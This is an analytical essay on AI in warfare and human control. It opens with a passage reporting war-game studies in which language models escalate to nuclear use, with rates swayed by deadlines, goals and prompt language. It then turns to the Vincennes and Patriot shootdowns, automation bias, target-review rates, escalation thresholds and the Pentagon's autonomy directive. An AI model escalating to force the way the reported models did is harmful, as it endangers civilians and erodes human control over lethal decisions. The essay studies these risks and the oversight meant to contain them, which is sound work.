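A model that launches nuclear weapons every time in one test and almost never in another has no fixed tendency to use them. Much of its behaviour seems to depend on the goal it was given and on whether it will get another turn. However, the studies differ in many ways, and choosing a move in a board game against a defenceless opponent is not the same as advising a real government.

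Seemingly minor changes can also affect what models decide. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese prompt. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate in the English runs to 93%. Answers varied even when the question stayed the same. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, and the models gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that gap may reflect the two countries' real policies.

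*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the prompt stressed coercion, and emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation. The study counted harsh rhetoric and economic pressure as escalation, so its rates don't measure the risk of nuclear war. But the results suggest that newer models are still sensitive to how the prompt describes the problem.

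### Would people have done better?

Payne had no human players, so his results can't show that models are more warlike than people in the same position. Results from human war games are mixed. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and shocked its participants. But the political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American government war games from 1958 to 1972 and found the players generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. A fair test would have officials play Payne's scenarios with the same scoring and accidents.

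Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data about models, not about human decisions. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, given their training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to accept defeat or stop a war that has gone nuclear. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts only in private meetings, which never become training data. This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it by training a model on different books.

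No government has said it will let a language model command its nuclear forces. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists and will do so more. According to Axios, the American military used Claude during its raid on Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. A model that only advises can't launch anything, which is a safeguard when the person receiving the advice has time to question it. The safeguard is weaker for the operators de Roucy-Rochegonde describes, who have little time and tend to approve what the system proposes.

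None of the games with models put the players under time pressure in the ordinary sense. The players moved in turns, and a turn could represent an hour or a week. These games provide evidence about what models choose. Only RAND's game, in which people were in command, provides direct evidence about the effects of speed.

### Giving a model an aim and a deadline

Suppose the frigate's government asks a model to plan convoys that will get twelve tankers through the strait by Friday without starting a war. On Thursday night, three tankers are still waiting. The target and deadline are exact, but the risk of war is a matter of judgement. GPT-5.2 stopped holding back in a similar position. The model might recommend sinking patrol boats that on Monday it had advised the captain to leave alone.

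The government could reduce the danger by telling the model how bad failure would be compared with a war. An instruction such as "Nine tankers by Friday is acceptable, and a war is not" gives the model an alternative to winning, which Payne's scenarios mostly ruled out. The government could also withhold the deadline. Chupilkin's models fought less often when they weren't told when the game would end, but a model can't do much to meet a deadline it hasn't been given.

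Testing would also have to change. A navy that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne recommends testing models with and without time pressure, and the repeated runs by Jensen and colleagues show that one trial of each would not be enough. Choosing models by how often they win is even riskier, because under Payne's scoring the navy would have picked Claude for open-ended crises and GPT-5.2 for urgent ones, in both cases the model that escalated more readily.

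Combat at machine speed may create deadlines that no minister set. The frigate can respond to an incoming missile only before it hits, and a drone can ask for orders only before it loses its radio link. No published game has tested whether a model treats such deadlines as GPT-5.2 treated turn 15. If a model does, it will become less restrained as people run out of time to correct it.

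## How much time does a person need for control to be real?

An officer with a switch that stops a frigate's interceptors has real control over them only if he has enough time to use it. That time must cover five steps: detecting that something is happening, understanding what it is, consulting anyone whose approval or knowledge is necessary, deciding, and transmitting the order to whatever will carry it out.

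intervention time = detecting + understanding + consulting + deciding + transmitting

Control is possible only if this total is shorter than the time available before the action becomes irreversible, or before waiting costs the ship.

Suppose a missile fired at a frigate will reach it in 140 seconds. The radar needs 10 seconds to confirm the missile, and an officer needs 30 to rule out an airliner, 60 to call headquarters and get an answer, and 15 to decide. The order and the launch take another 10. These invented figures add up to 125 seconds, which leaves 15 for the interceptor to reach the missile. A navy that wants more margin will probably cut the call to headquarters, because it takes longest and the ship can fire without it. But that call is the only step in which a minister, or anyone else off the ship, could have a say.

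### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988. Its combat system, Aegis, recorded what the ship's sensors detected and many of the buttons the crew pressed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares these recordings with the crew's testimony. The *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used.

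| Minutes after detection | Airliner's height and distance in the ship's data | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 feet, 47 nautical miles | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 1 | 2,500 feet, 44 miles | Checked the airline timetable |
| 2 | 4,000 feet, 40 miles | Began radio warnings, which got no answer |
| 3 | 6,160 feet, 34 miles | Reported an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 4 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles | Told the regional commander they would fire at 20 miles |
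| 5 | 9,200 feet, 22 miles | Held fire as it passed 20 miles |
| 6 | 11,230 feet, 16 miles | Began reporting that it was descending |
| 7 | 12,370 feet, 12 miles | Fired |

The airliner climbed the whole way, stayed inside its assigned corridor and transmitted a civilian code. It was identified as an F-14 because of an operator's mistake. He left the device that queries transponders aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the reply he received probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Another check failed when the sailor who looked through the timetable missed the flight. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes that error to the dark room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

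Captain Will Rogers first heard of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. One officer told him it might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The altitudes reported to him were correct until the last 20 or 30 seconds. Then a petty officer began to call out, and finally to shout, that the aircraft was descending. Rogers's main air defence adviser had the correct altitude on a console in front of him but didn't look at it. Navy medical staff suggested that the petty officer, already convinced that an F-14 was attacking, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief.

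The crew detected the aircraft in seconds. Within about three minutes they had misunderstood what they were seeing, and nobody corrected the mistake in the next four. They consulted the regional commander, who agreed to the shooting provided they warned the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data of his own and couldn't check their description. While the order was being transmitted, one officer kept pressing the wrong buttons, and a colleague asked more than twenty times for an authorisation that this officer hadn't completed. Seventeen seconds passed between the turn of the firing key and the launch.

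More time might not have saved the airliner, because pressure seems to have done at least as much harm as the shortage of time. The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, tracked the airliner over the same minutes. Some of the crew took it for a civilian flight, and the captain judged that it was not a threat. But they were under less pressure, since the airliner wasn't heading for their ship and nobody was shooting at them.

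The investigators cleared everyone involved, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, put the main blame on Iran. Although the investigators were judging their own service, they recorded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data alone. Aegis gave the right height and transponder code, but Crowe pointed out at the time that it couldn't identify types of aircraft. People had to work out what the plane was. Some later accounts overstate what Aegis did. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that the system correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected its answer.

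The crew's error also reached Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Fifteen years after the *Vincennes* crew misread good data, American crews operating the Patriot air-defence missile system in Iraq trusted bad data. Patriot has semi-automatic and automatic modes. John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, writes in an essay published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that the human side of automation is often the hardest part to get right.

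On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both men aboard. On 2 April another Patriot unit killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In both cases the system had classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile. A British inquiry found that the first crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the Tornado would probably have stopped looking like a missile as its course changed. In the second case, according to Scharre's *Army of None*, a commander told a battery to make its launchers ready, and the launchers fired without anyone ordering it because the battery was in automatic mode.

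The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and that none of them did any damage. But allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that the two shootdowns of allied aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two out of eleven.

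The board found that crews worked under a largely automatic procedure and that the army had trained them to trust the software. This would suit a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

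The board recommended more control for operators, but that would have been of limited help in 2003. The equipment for telling friend from foe worked very badly, as it had in many exercises, and a battery could be "very much alone", with a weak link even to its own headquarters. A crew member who doubted the screen had few other ways to find out what was coming. An extra minute helps a crew much more if they can use it to call somebody with a different radar.

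### Why people go along with the machine

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong, and the adviser was described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

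People changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those who got AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a middling amount, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI seems to make people more willing to defer to it, though the differences are modest. Many participants had good reason to want help, because they had got only about 2.7 of their five practice aircraft right, barely better than chance.

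Kahn and her co-authors gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 original participants of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When only trials where the AI was wrong are counted, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% and 18.2%. Cadets also responded more to how well tested the adviser was than to whether it was a machine. Military training may explain the cadets' results, but the experiment can't show that it does, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

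The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This figure is doubtful as evidence of serious algorithm aversion, because it seems to include cadets who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each would produce about 524 easy trials with AI advice, and the paper counts 516.

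Neither experiment isolates time pressure, because the shorter rounds also hid more of the aircraft. The experiments also could not test whether people step in when they should but nothing prompts them to. Failing to do so is the mistake a supervisor of an automatic weapon is most likely to make. In earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite, people made more of these errors with an aid that was consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A better machine makes fewer mistakes, but the person watching it may also catch a smaller share of them.

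### Approving a thousand targets a day

Most targets in a bombing campaign aren't incoming threats, so officers could study each one for an hour if there were few enough of them. The number of targets limits how much attention each one gets.

The best-known claim about review times comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that operators spent about 20 seconds approving each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a militant. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, also includes the Israeli military's reply that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that the figures are "baseless in fact". Kahn and colleagues, relying on later press reporting, think the 20-second figure was probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected how much uncertainty commanders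 had agreed to accept. If so, a slower review under the same standard might have approved many of the same people.

The number of targets is better documented. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said one AI system could produce about 100 a day, compared with the roughly 50 a year the military had found before. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, calculated an average of about 478 targets a day from Israel's early figures for Gaza. In Lebanon in September 2024, Israel announced 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours.

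The United States struck over 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran in 2026. Harding (2026), in *AI at war in Iran*, counts 5,500 strikes after 11 days. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* puts the number of targets above 13,000 by 9 April, or roughly 320 a day on average. Admiral Cooper said that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that a human always made the final decision.

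These totals don't show how long anyone spent looking at each target. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says the first day's targets came from a list Central Command had kept for a long time, so officers may have studied many of them months or years before. Defense One (2026) describes a process in which intelligence staff build the list and mark places such as schools as off limits, a specialist matches weapons to targets, and a lawyer advises the commander. Maven shortens at least some of these steps. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says officers "supposedly" review every target, and that it is unclear whether AI played any part in the American strike that killed over 170 people, most of them children, at a school in Minab on the first day.

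A simple calculation shows what careful review would cost. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets a day and one person checks each.

| Time per target | Reviewer-hours a day | Reviewers needed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | fewer than 1 |
| 90 seconds | 25 | about 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 |

Keeping seven reviewers on duty around the clock takes 21 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a small expense in a campaign whose long-range missiles cost about $3.5 million each, but it looks larger to a headquarters that adopted AI to reduce its staff. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of over 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and spent ten minutes on each, the review would take up more than eight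 hours of everyone's day and leave nobody to do the rest of the work.

How much a reviewer could achieve in ten minutes depends on what they can look at. As of 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in US military tests, compared with 84% for human analysts. A reviewer could catch many such errors with fresh imagery, but not with only the system's own summary. Faster analysis also doesn't necessarily lead to more care. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early AI targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians.

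### Matching the control to the clock

| Form of control | Where it fits best | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | Planned attacks | Becomes a habit as numbers rise |
| Supervision with a veto | Defence against missiles | The supervisor notices too late |
| Limits on area and duration, chosen beforehand | Fighting at machine speed, or with radios jammed | Nobody foresaw the situation |
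| Enforced minimum delay | Targets that will still be there tomorrow | Costs lives when an attack is already on its way |
| More staff | Long lists of targets | Can't shorten a single decision |

Human approval of each strike has the most support in principle. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want immediate human approval whenever a system chooses or engages a target. They accept the delay because they think only people can judge whether the harm to civilians would be proportionate. They don't say how long a delay would be acceptable, and for the frigate it may be a few seconds.

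Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, largely agrees with Petraeus and Flanagan that commanders exercise control mainly before machines act. He thinks control shouldn't be judged by whether commanders can interrupt every action, and he sees more danger in passive commanders than in fast machines. This view is realistic about speed, but it requires commanders to foresee a great deal. The drones that would chase a smuggler and ignore a minelaying dhow also had limits set in advance. Short authorisations help because commanders don't have to see as far ahead. A commander can predict the traffic in the strait for the next six hours much better than for the next month.

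A required delay works best when combined with staff support. Software could refuse to accept an approval until a target's file had been open for five minutes, but a tired officer might spend most of that time looking at something else. A hypothetical scenario in The Cove gives an Australian commander 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and gives a legal adviser 30. Its proposals include a second reviewer for riskier strikes and a short list of questions for the lawyer to ask, including what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. Nobody seems to have tested these proposals, but they would give people something specific to do with the time. A pause can also come after a strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a 2026 commentary, objects that no American rule requires a halt and an independent audit after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

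Extra staff can get through a target list faster because one officer can study a bridge while another studies a depot. The steps in responding to a single missile mostly have to happen in order, so twenty more people in the frigate's control room would save little time and might add confusion. A government that says it has no time for careful review is therefore often right about missile defence, but for planned strikes it has mostly chosen not to pay for enough staff.

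### When waiting costs lives

Rogers was thinking of the frigate *Stark*. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship in the Persian Gulf before its crew had fired a shot, and 37 sailors died. Patriot crews faced a similar problem on land. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another. According to the slides, failing to fire could lead to thousands of deaths, while hitting a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people.

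Those numbers imply a very low bar for firing. If *p* is the probability that the object is a missile, firing saves more lives on average than waiting when

p > lives lost by firing wrongly ÷ (lives lost by firing wrongly + lives lost by failing to fire)

If a mistaken shot would kill 10 people and a missile would kill 1,000, a crew should fire at anything with more than a 1% chance of being a missile. This threshold depends heavily on the estimated harm. The Iraqi missile that hit a barracks in Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 American soldiers. With that death toll, and a crew of two at risk from a mistaken shot, the threshold rises to about 7%. The formula also assumes that the crew must choose now. If another half-minute would be enough to identify the object and still leave time to intercept it, waiting is better than deciding immediately, as it probably would have been with the Tornado.

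People can also escalate. David Carlson, who commanded the *Sides*, later blamed the shooting on Rogers's aggressiveness, and Rogers's crew mistook a climbing airliner for a diving fighter. A machine that acted on height and transponder code might have let it pass. But a machine would have followed whatever rule somebody gave it, and the regional command's directive labelled every aircraft leaving Iran "assumed enemy". A machine set to fire on any such aircraft within 20 miles would have destroyed Flight 655 more than a minute sooner than Rogers did. He used that minute to wait for a sign that the aircraft was harmless, but his crew missed the signs they had.

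### Approving every shot in an unwanted war

An operator who approves a strike decides only whether an object is the kind of target he has orders to hit and whether he may hit it now. He can judge both correctly every time, even in a war his government would rather end. Political control concerns whether forces should be hitting that kind of target at all, and giving the operator more time does not settle that question.

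O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, describes something similar. Former officials told him that the targeting systems had largely worked as programmed. Yet after nine months the war continued, and American support for it was falling. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the systems don't address whether more strikes bring strategic success. Bombing campaigns disappointed governments long before AI, so the software may deserve little of the blame. But it can supply new targets faster than leaders can find out whether hitting the last ones made any difference.

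Ministers can't keep control by approving each strike themselves. If a cabinet spent an hour every morning on 1,000 targets, it would have 3.6 seconds for each. It could spend the same hour considering whether to go on striking ports, whether to leave the capital alone while talks continue, and whether permission to strike should run out on Friday unless ministers renew it. Ministers need days rather than seconds to make those decisions, along with reports from people who aren't running the strikes.

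## At what points should a machine have to stop and ask?

Ministers who have no time to approve each strike can decide beforehand which strikes must wait for their approval. Such escalation thresholds delay only the actions the government most wants to control. Choosing them is hard because they must match what the government cares about, and the machine must be able to detect when it reaches one.

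### Kahn's ladder and its firebreaks

The best-known list of such points is Herman Kahn's ladder of escalation, which Payne adapted for his war game. Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) divides a conflict between nuclear powers into 44 steps. A show of force is step 5 and a large conventional war is step 12. The top step is "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything they have without any aim.

Kahn marked six thresholds between groups of steps. Strategists often call them firebreaks, after the cleared ground that keeps a forest fire from spreading. One lies before the open use of nuclear weapons, another before attacks on the enemy's homeland, and the last before attacks on cities. Two governments can move several steps without crossing a firebreak and still be fighting the same kind of war.

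Oddly, Kahn put "barely nuclear war" at step 15, several steps below the firebreak against nuclear use. This step covers the use of a nuclear weapon by accident or without permission, or a deliberate use that the weapon's owner passes off as one of these. Its placement implies that two governments could overlook even a nuclear explosion if both chose to treat it as a mistake. Whether a firebreak holds therefore depends partly on what each side believes the other intended.

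Schelling explained why some limits hold even though the two sides never negotiate them. In the Second World War, both sides could keep to "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom. Rivers, coastlines and national borders work well for the same reason. Each side can see them and expects the other to see them too. A limit of 40 shells a day would not work this way, because the other side would not guess the number or notice if it rose to 45.

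Machines are good at counting shells and measuring distances, but poor at judging what an enemy will regard as a new kind of war. A threshold can still be useful even if the enemy doesn't know about it, because it makes the machine stop and ask. A government can use numbers for its internal checks and put the most important check, which goes to ministers, just short of a line that the other side is likely to recognise. If the frigate's neighbour would see any attack on its coast as the start of a war, the drones should need a minister's approval before they fire at the coast, however small the weapon.

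### How forces already grade permission to fire

Air-defence crews work under one of three standing orders. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Weapons free therefore lets them fire at an aircraft that answers no radio calls and sends no recognisable code, while weapons tight does not. A commander can change the order for a whole sector with a two-word radio message.

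Certain targets also require higher approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's permission for any strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, *The New York Times* reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The rule may have discouraged commanders from proposing the worst strikes, but it may also have become a formality, as any threshold can when people reach it often.

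### A table for the strait

The table applies both ideas to the drones that patrol ahead of the tankers. All the numbers are invented.

| | Drones may act alone | An officer supervises and can veto | A commander must approve first | Only ministers can approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Missiles and drones attacking a ship | Other drones, uncrewed boats | Crewed boats | Warships, crewed aircraft, anything on land |
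| **Place** | Within 5 km of the frigate or a tanker | The rest of the patrol box | Shipping lanes outside the box | Within 10 km of the neighbour's coast |
| **Effect** | Jamming, or destroying a missile or drone in flight | Warning shots, or sinking an uncrewed boat | Any likely death | More than ten likely deaths, or the loss of a warning radar |
| **Shots by all the drones in the past 24 hours** | Up to 10 | 11 to 20 | 21 to 40 | More than 40 |

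If the rows give different answers, the strictest one applies. Suppose an uncrewed boat is heading for a tanker 3 kilometres away, and the drones have fired five shots that day. The drones could act alone based on the location and the number of shots, but an officer must supervise because of the target. If the drones had already fired 22 shots, they would need a commander's approval to sink the same boat. Ministers would have to decide whether to attack a crewed boat laying mines 6 kilometres from the neighbour's coast, because of its location.

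The rules need an exception that always lets a drone intercept something about to hit a ship, even after the total has been reached. These interceptions would still count towards the total, so after a morning with 25 of them, a commander would have to approve every later warning shot. That seems right, since a commander ought to be paying attention on such a day.

Ministers could approve the sinking of minelayers close to the coast in advance, for a few days at a time, so that the political decision doesn't require a telephone call in the middle of a fight.

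### Why the total matters

A rule applied to each shot separately can permit every step of a war. If the drones sank nine minelayers in an afternoon, the first three rows would treat the ninth the same as the first.

The same thing can happen in an exchange of fire between drones. In the earlier example with a growth factor *g* of 1.1, every reply by the frigate's drones was milder than the attack before it, so a rule requiring restraint would have passed them all. The total still climbs. If the drones' first reply is one shot, then after *n* rounds:

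total shots = (gⁿ − 1) ÷ (g − 1)

If each round lasts ten seconds, the drones pass 20 shots in the twelfth round, after about two minutes, and 40 shots in the seventeenth, after less than three minutes. Without a limit, they would have fired about 164 shots after five minutes. The rule in the fourth row of the table brings in a commander and then ministers while the exchange is still fairly small, even though each shot looks reasonable on its own.

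The limit on shots has to cover the whole force. If each of eight drones had its own limit of 40, together they could fire 320 shots before any of them had to ask. But when their communications are jammed, the drones can't share how many shots they have fired. The navy could allot each drone five of the 40 shots before it leaves, but then the drone in the busiest spot would use up its five while the others still had shots left.

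The table counts shots over the past 24 hours because a count that restarted at midnight would allow 40 shots just before midnight and 40 just after. A force that stayed just under 40 a day would still fire almost 280 shots in a week. A second, weekly total would catch that.

Counting deaths would be closer to what the two governments care about, but a drone can only roughly estimate how many people it has killed, whereas it can always count the shots it has fired.

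### Where thresholds fail

An enemy can do a lot of harm without crossing a line. Schelling compared this to a child whose parents tell him to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands in the shallows, then wades a little deeper, and it is never obvious that he has disobeyed.

In May 2024 the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., said that a deliberate act that killed a Filipino in the disputed waters of the South China Sea would be very close to an act of war. Less than three weeks later, Chinese coast guard crews carrying knives and axes stopped a Philippine supply mission, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. It's impossible to know whether the Chinese crews had Marcos's threshold in mind, but they stayed below it. The drones could also count hostile acts by the neighbour that were each too small to justify firing, and report to ministers when the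 total passed a limit.

The two sides may also see the line in different places. In October 1950 China warned Washington, through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that it would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the old border between North and South Korea. American officials thought this was a bluff and expected more trouble at the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. By the time American troops got near the river, a large Chinese army was already in Korea. A smaller dispute arose in March 2007, when Iranian forces seized 15 British sailors and marines in the northern Gulf. Britain said they had been in Iraqi waters, while Iran said they had been in its own. The two countries were using different boundaries because Iran and Iraq had never agreed on one there.

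A machine told to ask before crossing a boundary may not know when it has reached it. In January 2016 ten American sailors in two small boats strayed into Iranian waters near Farsi Island without knowing where they were, and Iran held them overnight. A drone whose satellite navigation the enemy is jamming could make the same mistake, so it should have to stop and ask several kilometres before the boundary, and earlier when its position is uncertain. The rule about crews also depends on something the drone may not know. If it can't tell whether anyone is aboard a boat, it is safer to assume someone is, but the enemy could exploit that by putting a dummy at the wheel.

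The ship can also be lost during the wait for an answer. A boat travelling at 40 knots covers 5 kilometres in about four minutes. A commander could approve a shot in that time if he was at his desk. In the hour it might take to assemble a few ministers, the boat would travel 74 kilometres. A government that reserves an urgent decision for ministers in effect accepts the loss of whatever the shot would have saved, unless it has decided beforehand.

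A government can accept losing a drone more easily than losing a crew. No captain should have to let his sailors drown while he waits for permission to fire, but a navy can program a drone to hold its fire and sink. This may be the best argument for putting machines near a dangerous line, provided that the government is willing to lose them. However, the tankers behind the drones have crews, who would be exposed while the drones waited for an answer.

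An enemy can also exploit the limit on total shots. The neighbour might send cheap drones all morning to use up the 40 shots, then send its boats once a minister had to approve every shot at them. A commander who saw this happening would have to ask for a larger allowance before reaching the limit. This is clumsy, but the government would learn from the request that somebody was testing its defences.

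### Whether to tell the enemy

Schelling's argument supports publishing a threshold, because the neighbour can't avoid a line it has never heard of. In May 2020, after Iranian boats had repeatedly crossed close in front of American warships, the US Navy published a notice warning mariners in the Gulf that it might treat any armed vessel within 100 metres of one of its ships as a threat. Iranian captains who wanted to stay out of trouble then knew what distance to keep.

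The case for keeping the limit secret is that an enemy who knows exactly where it is can work right up to it, or cross it on purpose to start an incident. Publishing a limit and then not enforcing it also damages a government's credibility, as President Obama found in 2013, a year after he had called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line.

Secrecy doesn't last, though. During the Vietnam War, secret American rules kept bombers away from the centres of Hanoi and Haiphong and from a strip along the Chinese border. The North Vietnamese could see where the bombs fell, and they used the safe areas for supplies and fighter bases.

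A mixture of public and secret limits probably works best. The frigate's government could announce that its drones will not fire at the coast and that boats should stay 500 metres from any tanker. It could keep the shot totals secret, since they exist to alert its own commanders and the neighbour has no innocent use for them. The navy's 2020 notice was a similar mixture, giving the distance but saying only that the navy "may" see a threat. The neighbour still could not check the drones' software, so it would believe the announcement only after watching the drones for some weeks. A stray shot at the coast would do more damage after such a promise than before it.

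### What the American directive requires

The most detailed public rules on these questions are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It doesn't ban such weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects news reports that say it does.

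The central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has deliberately left "appropriate" vague. The Congressional Research Service explains that judgment here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

The directive also contains something close to a threshold. A weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from an operator before it continues. But each commander decides what he intends, and if his intentions are broad enough, the weapon will never have to stop and ask. The directive sets no limits of its own and doesn't require a running total.

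Politically appointed officials are involved much earlier. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. It needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Substantial changes to its software or intended targets require a fresh review. The deputy defense secretary can waive these requirements in cases of "urgent military need", though since the defence act for 2026 the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of each waiver. The officials judge a type of weapon, not whether it should be firing in a particular strait in a particular week.

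Some weapons need no senior review. The main exemption is for machines that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target only "materiel", meaning equipment. Ships are equipment, so the exemption probably allows these machines to fire on a crewed attack boat as well as a missile. The table for the strait treats those two targets very differently. Another exemption lets supervised machines fire to protect other machines, even when no person is at risk.

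Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. They may attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla but not a general class of boat. If the frigate's drones were American, a setting that let them attack any small boat approaching a tanker at speed would therefore make them autonomous.

The distinction can become unclear during an attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that a scout spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, and it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that might have been part of it. At sea, a flotilla could scatter among fishing boats.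 A cautious rule would require the drones to ask for approval again once the targets scatter.

The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or mines. These are large gaps, because cyber weapons can act very fast and mines can stay active long after they have served their purpose. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged the directive as a whole an inadequate answer to the dangers of autonomous weapons. Outsiders also can't tell how well the review works, because, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through it.

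### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and correct it.

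The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version of the directive had become public by early December. One may still exist, because the law requires the secretary to report changes only to the defence committees, within 30 days. Vincent's 2 December report on the timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't mention the directive. The 2023 text still applies unless the Pentagon has quietly replaced it.

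Those who want the directive updated don't all want the same changes. CSIS argues that it should cover the software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them, as well as the weapons. It also wants American forces to experiment with autonomy sooner, because Russia learns from every engagement. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, also thinks an update makes sense. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he finds more continuity with the previous administration's policy than the memorandum's language suggests, but he doubts whether this White House will carry out the parts about accountability.

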